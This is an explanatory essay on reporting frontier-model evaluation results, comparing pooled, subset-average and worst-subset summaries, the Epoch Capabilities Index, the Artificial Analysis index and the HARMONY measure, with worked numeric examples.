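# Reporting frontier-model evaluation results across many settings without hiding failures

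## How one model comes to have thousands of results

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. Its developer tests it before release, and outside organisations test it afterwards and sometimes before. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Some benchmarks measure ability in mathematics, programming or legal work, while others measure behaviour, such as how often the model helps with a request it should refuse.

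Most readers see a model's results as a handful of numbers in a launch announcement or on a leaderboard. The system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests at release, contains many more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and its capabilities chapter alone covers more than thirty evaluations. Outside testers publish results too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected published scores from developers, leaderboards and test logs, and counted 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, on 118 benchmarks from 19 organisations. Nearly all of those results are averages over many marked answers.

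### From a question to a score

Surge AI's benchmark GDP.pdf tests whether a model can work from long professional documents. Each of its 100 tasks is an **item**, the smallest unit of a benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, gives a model each task five times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each attempt is a **run**, so 100 items produce 500 runs. A run counts as a success only if another language model judges that the answer meets every criterion for that task. The tasks come from ten professional domains, and each domain is a **subset**, a named part of a benchmark. In other benchmarks, a subset might be a school subject, a language or a category of risk.

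An evaluator who runs each item five times must combine the five results into one score before averaging over items. Suppose a model solves an item in two of its five runs. The mean gives 0.4, a rule that credits the model if any run succeeds gives 1, and a rule that requires all five to succeed gives 0. Test programs also have different defaults. The widely used open-source program lm-evaluation-harness keeps only the first run, according to its *Scoring and Metrics*. Inspect, the program of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes the mean, according to AISI's *Scoring Metrics*.

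A **setting** is the conditions of a run: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on, and how long the model may reason before it answers. Developers now let users adjust how long a model may reason. Anthropic offers up to five effort levels on its recent models, from low to max. Docker's documentation lists six for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on, and four for Google's Gemini 3. Published scores have started to include the setting in the model's name. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives the top two scores on one ranking as 59 for "Gemini 4 Carbon (high)" and 57 for "GPT-6 Astra (max)".

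The **harness**, the software that runs the model on the items, gives it tools and collects its answers, also varies. For one benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis uses a harness that lets the model take up to 500 turns and run code on a machine without internet access. For another benchmark, the harness stops the model after 50 turns. Such settings can change a score, so a result means little to a reader who doesn't know them.

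A **cell** is the result for one model on one subset at one setting. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's results on one GDP.pdf domain at high effort and at low effort are two cells.

### Five levels and a second axis

Leaderboards usually flatten all this into a triple of model, benchmark and score. Reuel and colleagues object that the triple hides structure which almost every benchmark has, and they replace it with a path through five levels:

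- a *family* of related benchmarks, such as everything that descends from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects;
- a *composite*, which bundles several benchmarks under one name (a benchmark need not belong to one);
- the *benchmark* itself, with a defined set of items and a scoring method;
- the *split*, their word for a subset;
- the *metric*, or scoring rule, such as accuracy.

Their worked example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The path runs from the MATH family to Artificial Analysis's composite, then to the MATH-500 benchmark, then to its advanced-math split, and ends at accuracy. So 0.994 is the share of correct answers on one part of one version of the test, in one organisation's collection. The original claim omits these details, so a reader could mistake the score for a result on the whole of MATH.

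The levels are applied a little inconsistently in practice. Reuel and colleagues give MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as an example of a benchmark, while the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, a guide to the same project, places it one level up, among the composites. The benchmarks in a composite can also change between versions. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine benchmarks and no longer includes MATH-500. Even so, each score belongs to a path, and two scores with the same benchmark name may belong to different paths.

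None of the five levels records the setting. The project stores it separately, as fields attached to each result, so two results can share a whole path and still disagree. Three organisations have published MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, probably because they set up the test differently. The project's website shows the median of such scores in its summary view, which adds another step of averaging between the reader and the runs. The results can be pictured as a grid, with the paths down the side and the settings across the top.

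Suppose a release covers 35 benchmarks, about as many as the capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card, and each benchmark has ten subsets on average. (MMLU has 57 subjects and the multilingual test that Artificial Analysis uses has 16 languages, but many benchmarks have only a few parts.) That makes 350 subsets. Five effort levels, tools on or off, and two safeguard configurations make 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 settings, so the model's grid of results has 350 × 20 = 7,000 cells. At 100 items per subset and one run per item, filling the grid would take 700,000 runs.

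These figures are illustrative, but the two safeguard configurations are real. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. It did not run every evaluation on every version. It chose versions based on whether it wanted to know what the model can do or what an ordinary user would encounter, and it states its choice in each section. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves most of the grid empty. A report's **coverage** is the share of the planned items, subsets and settings that testers actually ran and counted.

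Even a small part of the grid requires many runs. The nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index contain 5,156 items, which with repeats means 6,252 runs for one model in one setting. Testing the model at five effort levels would take 31,260 runs.

### Three ways to summarise a test

Suppose now that a tester has filled in one column of the grid, for one safety test, and wants a single number. Let the test have k subsets. Subset i has nᵢ items, the model fails fᵢ of them, and its failure rate there is rᵢ = fᵢ / nᵢ. Three summaries are in common use or have serious advocates:

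- **pooled average** = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)
- **subset average** = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k
- **worst-subset score** = the largest of r₁, r₂, …, rₖ

If a benchmark counts successes instead of failures, the worst-subset score is the lowest value. Statisticians call the pooled average a micro-average and the subset average a macro-average.

Consider an invented safety test with 1,000 items in four subsets of very unequal size, and two invented models, A and B.

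| | Items | A fails | A's rate | B fails | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset 1 | 700 | 7 | 1% | 35 | 5% |
| Subset 2 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 10 | 5% |
| Subset 3 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 4 | 5% |
| Subset 4 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 1 | 5% |
| Pooled average | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% | 50 | 5.0% |
| Subset average | | | 17% | | 5% |
| Worst subset | | | 60% | | 5% |

A looks almost twice as safe as B on the pooled average, but more than three times as dangerous on the subset average and twelve times as dangerous on the worst subset. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct and use the same 2,000 marked answers.

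The scores differ in how much weight they give the 20-item subset. It counts for 2% of the pooled average, because it holds 2% of the items, and for 25% of the subset average, because it is one of four subsets. A's worst-subset score depends on it alone. B fails at the same rate in every subset, so it gets 5% under any weighting. If the other three subsets stay weighted in proportion to their sizes, B has the lower failure rate once the small subset counts for more than about 6%. Pooling could hide even complete failure on this subset, because if A had failed all 20 items, its pooled failure rate would have been 3.5%, still below B's.

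Each summary suits a different purpose. The pooled average is the chance that the model fails an item drawn at random from the whole test. It estimates the failure rate in real use only if the mix of requests in the test matches the mix that users send. The subset average is the chance that the model fails an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen subset. The worst-subset score applies to someone who already knows which kind of request the model handles worst and sends that kind on purpose.

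Subsets move in different directions in real releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. An average over those conversations would have offset the gain against the losses, and the result would have depended on how many conversations of each kind Anthropic had written.

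### Who sets the weights

Often the weights are a software default. In lm-evaluation-harness, a user can join several tests into a group and request a score for the group. lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks* describes an option, `weight_by_size`, that produces the pooled average when true, which is the default, and the subset average when false. The program pools MMLU's 57 subjects, so a subject with 200 questions counts four times as much as one with 50. The default may once have been false, as it is in what appears to be an older copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software. If so, two people who left the option alone could have computed different group scores from identical answers because they had installed different versions.

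Inspect's `grouped` function computes a score for each subset and adds an overall score under the label "all". By default, according to AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the overall score is the pooled average of all items. The user can switch it to the mean of the subset scores, or turn it off.

A tester who ran the safety test in the current version of either program with the default weighting would therefore get 2.7% for A and 5.0% for B. Changing one weighting option reverses the order. Neither program has a built-in option for the worst-subset score. lm-evaluation-harness' *Group Configuration* specifies that the mean is the only built-in way to combine subsets. Both programs accept a function written by the user, but somebody has to think of writing it. Both can also print the subset scores alongside the overall one, so A's 60% would be on the tester's screen. It disappears when somebody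 copies only the overall score into a slide.

Neither formula is much use across benchmarks, because different benchmarks produce different kinds of score. One benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index yields a percentage of tasks solved, and another yields an Elo rating, the system chess players use, computed from head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and then applies weights of its own choosing. Four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) get 25% each, and the benchmarks within a category divide its share. The result is an **index**, one score per model computed from many benchmarks. Its weights bear little relation to the number of items. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, supplies 3,000 of the 5,156 items, or 58%, and gets 15% of the weight. Terminal-Bench-Science supplies 70 items and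 also gets 15%. This may well be better than weighting benchmarks by their number of items, but different weights could rank a different model first.

### Four views of what to publish

People disagree about how a launch announcement should summarise 7,000 results, though nobody proposes printing them all. Some want a single score per model, because most readers need to compare models quickly and will not study a table. Others would publish the score of every subset, so that A's 1%, 2%, 5% and 60% appear next to its 2.7%. A third group, thinking mainly of safety tests, would lead with the worst result, because a person who wants to misuse a model needs only one weak spot. Reuel and colleagues care less about which summary comes first than about whether a reader can trace it, level by level and setting by setting, to the evidence behind it.

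## The case for a single score

A company choosing among thirty models can't read thirty system cards, and the developers won't all have run the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results that the research organisation Epoch AI collected for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The dataset has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about 19%, so two models could easily have no benchmark in common.

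Even when two models share a benchmark, it may not help to compare them, because it may be too hard or too easy for both. GPT-2 is much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, and some within months. Measuring how fast models have improved since 2023 therefore requires combining several benchmarks, and one way to do that is to place every model on a common scale. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number loses less information than one might expect.

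### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), based on the method of Ho and colleagues. (Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.) The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

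**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. More capable models should score higher, along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%, and the slope determines how steeply the curve climbs in the middle. The equation comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who took different exams. They apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole-benchmark averages because many benchmarks have no published item-level results (the model's answer and score on each question).

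Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI tests them on abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
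| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model at 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, so the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.97) = 0.72. On WeirdML, it is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives 0.59. The calculation also works backwards. If one model scored 59% on WeirdML and another scored 72% on ARC-AGI, the equation would put both at about 150, even with no test in common.

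Ho and colleagues estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. They start every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusts these values to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

An empty cell has no gap, so it adds nothing to the sum and nobody has to guess the missing score. The program can still compare models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. If many models took both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, which helps place a model that took only the new one. The links must be fairly dense, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

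Skipping missing results is safe only if they have nothing to do with how well the model would have scored. A developer could raise its model's estimated ability by publishing only its good results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the organisation's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whatever the outcome. Ho and colleagues found that abilities estimated from benchmarks that developers report were 0.12 units higher than those estimated from benchmarks that they don't, on a scale where the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

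The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI of 150 has meaning only in comparison with other values on the scale. A gain of ten points multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by one minus the expected score) by 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, whatever the model's starting ECI.

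The current index uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which produces a range of plausible abilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean of that range and a 90% interval. For example, it puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so a leaderboard that printed only the means would make the order look more certain than it is.

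Ho and colleagues used cross-validation to test how well one number per model predicts the scores. They repeatedly held back a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is impressive for such a simple description of 179 very different systems. But the error is larger than many differences that buyers care about, so the index can't replace a benchmark result when two models are close.

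The ability scores Ho and colleagues estimated for models also predict a measure outside the 38 benchmarks. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's figures, while the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. A few benchmarks accounted for more than 85%, but each of those comparisons covered at most 13 models.

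The longer record is probably the best argument for the index. Ho and colleagues used it to estimate that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. A benchmark that saturates in a year or two could hardly show this acceleration. Their method for detecting acceleration is still rough, since it also detected acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

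### A weighted average and its moving scale

Artificial Analysis uses a much simpler method to produce a single score. It runs every model itself on a fixed set of benchmarks, nine in the current version, and averages the results using weights it chose. Running every model itself is an advantage over the ECI, which mixes Epoch AI's own results with outside ones from different harnesses. Artificial Analysis admits that its index may not apply directly to every use, but is confident that no existing metric is more useful for comparing language models.

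A drawback of a single score is that its scale changes when its benchmarks change. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced several benchmarks that the top models had mastered, and the highest score fell from 73 to 50, VentureBeat reported. In June, after the benchmarks had changed again, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 60.

| Version | Month in 2026 | Top score |
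|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 50 |
| 4.1 | June | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 4.1.1 | August | 63 (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.3 | September | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

The rise from January to June reflects both better models and different tests, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The fall after August is easier to explain. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on 6 August and 51 in September. In between, the company added two benchmarks of professional work, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond, moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench and changed the weights, among other things. A reader who remembered the 63 and then saw OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 might have thought Astra was ten points behind, when it was two points ahead.

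Artificial Analysis rescores models when it changes the index, so scores within a version are comparable. Comparing scores over time is harder because the company released nine versions in 2026, counting small corrections, and by the November version it had changed or removed every benchmark in January's.

Replacing a benchmark with a harder one can lower a model's plain average sharply while barely changing its ECI score. If ARC-AGI were replaced with an equally steep benchmark ten points more difficult, the expected score of the model at 150 would fall from 72% to 24%, and its plain average over that benchmark and WeirdML would fall from 66% to 42%. In the ECI, the new benchmark would get a difficulty of 155.4 and the model would stay at about 150. Its estimate can still shift a little as new data arrive, because Epoch AI refits everything together.

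Fitted weights still depend on human choices. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though every answer would be the same. Artificial Analysis at least publishes its weights, so readers can dispute them.

### Evidence for a common factor

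Neither index would be much use if benchmark scores were only weakly correlated. In psychology, Charles Spearman's *g* factor, or general intelligence, refers to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) stresses in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, which is different from having many abilities.

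Scores on different AI benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. For two benchmarks in the same category, the median rank correlation was 0.79 (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation). For benchmarks from different categories, it was not much lower, at 0.68.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal-component analysis of the data behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Principal-component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that rates highly on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

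The second component was barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and the remaining components looked like noise. The second component had positive weights on tests in which a model operates software or does office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which explains the title.

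About half is less than "most", and even that figure may be too high. Many scores were missing, and unlike the ECI, this analysis had to fill them in using the five most similar cases, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which also raises the correlations. A buyer usually compares models released within a few months of each other, and a common factor may separate those much less well. Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one such factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found a single general factor and one that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

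The usefulness of a single score also depends on why the factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes the second component as a bit of evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. A single score can summarise tests a model has already taken under either explanation, but it is a much more trustworthy guide to performance on an unfamiliar kind of test if the deep explanation is correct.

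### What the score discards

The ECI discards the residual, which is the actual score minus the expected one. If the model at 150 scored 55% on ARC-AGI, where the equation predicts 72%, its residual would be −17 points. Real residuals follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Ho and colleagues' equation predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. A highly specialised model can excel at its speciality and still get a low ECI.

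A weighted average loses the same kind of information. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September, but Astra led 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable led on one benchmark of professional work. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models shows category scores next to the total. Mistral Large 4's total of 26 is made up of 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general tasks, so the total is a poor guide for someone who wants the model for science.

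Defenders of a single score can reply that evaluators can publish the gaps beside it. Ho and colleagues do this in a chart of predicted against actual scores for every benchmark, and Epoch AI has made the code public. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis goes further, with indexes for particular professions, including law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights, as its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains.

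This is a good reply. A residual can be more useful than the raw score, because few readers know whether 55% on ARC-AGI is good, but they can understand "17 points worse than expected for a model this able". Small residuals mean little when the typical prediction error is 10 points, but large ones are worth reporting next to the headline score.

However, this reply works only for benchmarks the model has been tested on, and only at the level of whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues use one average for all of MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions, so a very low score on one subject can be invisible in the residual. The invented model A, which failed 60% of 20 items, would enter the calculation as 2.7%.

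### Capability scores and safety failures

None of Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. One of them, Cybench, measures skill at hacking challenges, and a better result there raises the model's ability score. That is reasonable for an index of capability, but a higher ECI can therefore come with greater potential for misuse.

The Artificial Analysis index includes a little more about behaviour. In AutomationBench-AA, its test of office automation, a task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail, a condition it must not break while it works. The test counts for 5% of the index, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 68.5% contributed 3.4 points to its total of 53. If Astra had broken a guardrail in every task, it would have lost only those 3.4 points. Another 5% of the index rewards models for not inventing answers.

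The common factor might still predict some safety failures. A model may delete the wrong file because it misunderstood the instructions, and more capable models should make fewer such mistakes. But a developer can change what a model refuses without changing what it can do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, differ only in their safeguards, yet they can respond very differently to the same dangerous request. The correlation between mathematics and coding scores doesn't show whether safety scores move with them, so safety scores would have to be included in the same analysis. Even if safety and capability scores had a rank correlation of 0.68, the median between different categories of capability benchmark, a very capable model could still be among the least safe.

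A capability score is useful in safety work for showing how fast models are improving. Anthropic used its own version of the ECI this way when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. For refusals, Artificial Analysis announced a separate Safety Index in December 2026. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, so a model that refuses too little and one that refuses too much could get similar scores.

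## The case for results broken down by subset

Separate scores for harmful and harmless requests would show whether a model with a middling Safety Index refuses too little or too much.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) makes the general argument that an average describes how a system did over a whole collection of items, but a user wants to know how it will do in a particular situation. Its main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. A darker-skinned woman who saw only the overall accuracy would have expected an error rate of 10% for people like her.

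The 90% also depends on whose faces were in the test. Suppose, for simplicity, that a test contained only these two groups. The same system would score 90% if darker-skinned women made up 27% of the faces, 97.5% if they made up 5%, and 82% if they made up half.

Breakdowns can also show that two good systems make different mistakes. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists with the AI system, unaware that the individual errors are a reason to keep both.

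Burnell and colleagues propose four guidelines:

- Break results down by the features of the problem that affect performance, or might, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with them.
- Publish the result for every item.
- Publish the details of every item, including its labels.

They don't object to averages reported alongside a breakdown. They also welcomed model cards, which researchers proposed in 2019 as short documents describing a model and how its developer tested it. Today's system cards are much longer versions of the same idea.

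### Models with similar averages

The face classifier did one narrow task, but language models with similar averages can also have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages. Each item has labels for its subject, the skill it requires, and whether it depends on a particular culture.

BenchHub tested 15 models on about 33,000 English items and selected pairs whose overall accuracy differed by at most five points. For each pair, it calculated a profile gap, the average difference between the two models' scores in each category, regardless of which model was ahead. For example, if one model scores 75% on science and 65% on art, and another scores 65% and 75%, their averages are equal but their profile gap is ten points.

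The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. The median profile gap was 4.70 points across subjects (the largest was 8.46), 5.02 across skills, and 4.49 across the two cultural categories. BenchHub's three skill categories each hold thousands of items on average, so chance probably explains little of the skill gap.

A gap of five points won't matter to every buyer. The change in rankings is more striking, with 29.5% of all pairs of models swapping places between science and "art and sports". The models ranged from about 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, so many of these comparisons were between unequal models. Swaps are probably more common among models of similar capability, which are the ones a buyer is likely to have to choose between.

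### Losses behind a net gain

When developers retire old models, customers who built software on them have to move to a newer version. The new version usually has a better average score, but a customer cares about its own tasks, and the new version may do worse on some of them.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often this happens. They ran each of 900 items 50 times on each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The items came from SuperGPQA (500 items of graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH hard (100 olympiad mathematics problems) and IFBench (300 tests of following exact instructions).

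They counted an item as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance, according to a statistical test adjusted for the number of items. To check this rule, they shuffled the two models' results on each item 1,000 times, which removed any real difference between the models. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no items counted as changed.

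| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
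| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the six comparisons where the average rose, performance got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of items. These shares would probably be lower on many well-known benchmarks. Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that the models pass on some runs and fail on others, and rejected MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond because they had too few such items.

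The nine comparisons contain 202 losses, and a customer who ran each item only once would have missed most of them. When Xu and Wu picked one run at random from each model, only 87 of the 202 appeared as a change from right to wrong, and 10 appeared as improvements.

Losses on individual items are a reason to publish subset scores only if they cluster in particular subsets. If they were spread evenly, gains would outweigh losses in every subset, and the breakdown would look as reassuring as the average. Xu and Wu's results by subject suggest that at least some losses cluster. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the SuperGPQA average rose by 2.3 points, but the score on its 57 medical items fell by 3.2. With so few items, the medical result is suggestive at best, and the 27.5-point fall in military science is even weaker evidence because it rests on only four items.

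The size of a loss can also depend on how strictly answers are marked. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when small formatting differences were ignored. A customer whose software parses the model's output should care about the strict result, while someone who reads the answers may not notice a difference.

A breakdown also helps locate a fault. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested a company's AI agent that takes food and drink orders. They had 238 test cases, mostly in groups that each checked one component of the software around the language model. They then broke one component at a time. For six of the seven faults, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the matching group's pass rate fell by 25 to 91 points.

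| Broken component | Fall in overall pass rate (points) | Fall in matching group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Check for requests outside the agent's job | 1.7 | 36 |
| Detection of the customer's intent | 4.2 | 25 |
| Decision to escalate | 4.6 | 50 |
| Scan that blocks unwanted input | 5.0 | 63 |
| Rewriting of requests | 5.9 | 80 |
| Splitting of requests into smaller goals | 5.9 | 91 |

The difference is mostly arithmetic. Breaking the scan made 12 of the 19 cases in its group fail, which is 63% of the group but only 5% of all 238 cases. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the fall in the matching group is close to tautological, since they wrote each group to test a particular component. Most of the other groups' pass rates barely changed, which is more informative because it helps locate the broken part. The seventh fault, in a component that many others rely on, lowered the pass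 rates of nine groups and cut the overall pass rate by 26 points.

I'd be wary of taking this as proof that averages hide faults. -->

The tests never call a language model, so they give the same result every time, and all 238 cases passed before the experiment. Even a 1.7-point drop would therefore have stood out, and the breakdown showed where the fault was. On a benchmark of a model's own answers, which vary from run to run, a drop that small could easily be mistaken for noise.

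When a group has no test cases, Zhang and colleagues leave its result blank instead of reporting 100%, a practice worth copying. Four of their 23 groups were blank.

### Long tables and the HARMONY measure

A full breakdown of a frontier model's results could have thousands of rows, and few people would read it. Burnell and colleagues suggest putting the details in supplementary material or online, but readers still need to know when to look there.

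Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a second number beside the average as a warning. Their measure, HARMONY, runs from 0 to 1, and a low value means that the average represents the subsets poorly. Let wᵢ be subset i's share of the items, aᵢ the model's score on it, and μ the pooled average. The first step measures how close each subset's score is to the average:

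**Kᵢ = e^(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)**

K is 1 for a subset exactly at the average and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The value b determines how quickly it falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the subset scores from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. The next step multiplies each K by the subset's share of the items and rescales the results to add up to 1:

**pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)**

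HARMONY is the entropy of these values, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, divided by its maximum:

**HARMONY = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k**

Model A, a hypothetical example, failed 1%, 2%, 5% and 60% of the items in four subsets. Its pooled success rate is 97.3%, and b is about 0.030.

| | Share of items (w) | Success rate (a) | Closeness (K) | w × K | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
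| Subset 1 | 0.70 | 99% | 0.72 | 0.504 | 0.68 |
| Subset 2 | 0.20 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.189 | 0.26 |
| Subset 3 | 0.08 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.044 | 0.06 |
| Subset 4 | 0.02 | 40% | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Model A's HARMONY is 0.56, and Model B, which failed 5% of the items in every subset, gets 0.61. B scores below 1 because the measure also penalises subsets of unequal size. A's 60% failure rate puts it only 0.05 below B. If each subset had 250 items, A would get almost 0 and B would get 1. HARMONY can therefore fall sharply when a large subset is weak, but it barely changes when the weak subset is small, and a pooled average already hides small weak subsets best.

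Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed very similar items, which made the benchmarks more balanced. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The comparison is a little uneven because they removed as few as 5% of the items from benchmarks with high HARMONY and up to half from those with low HARMONY. However, they also checked how sensitive their results were to the amount removed.

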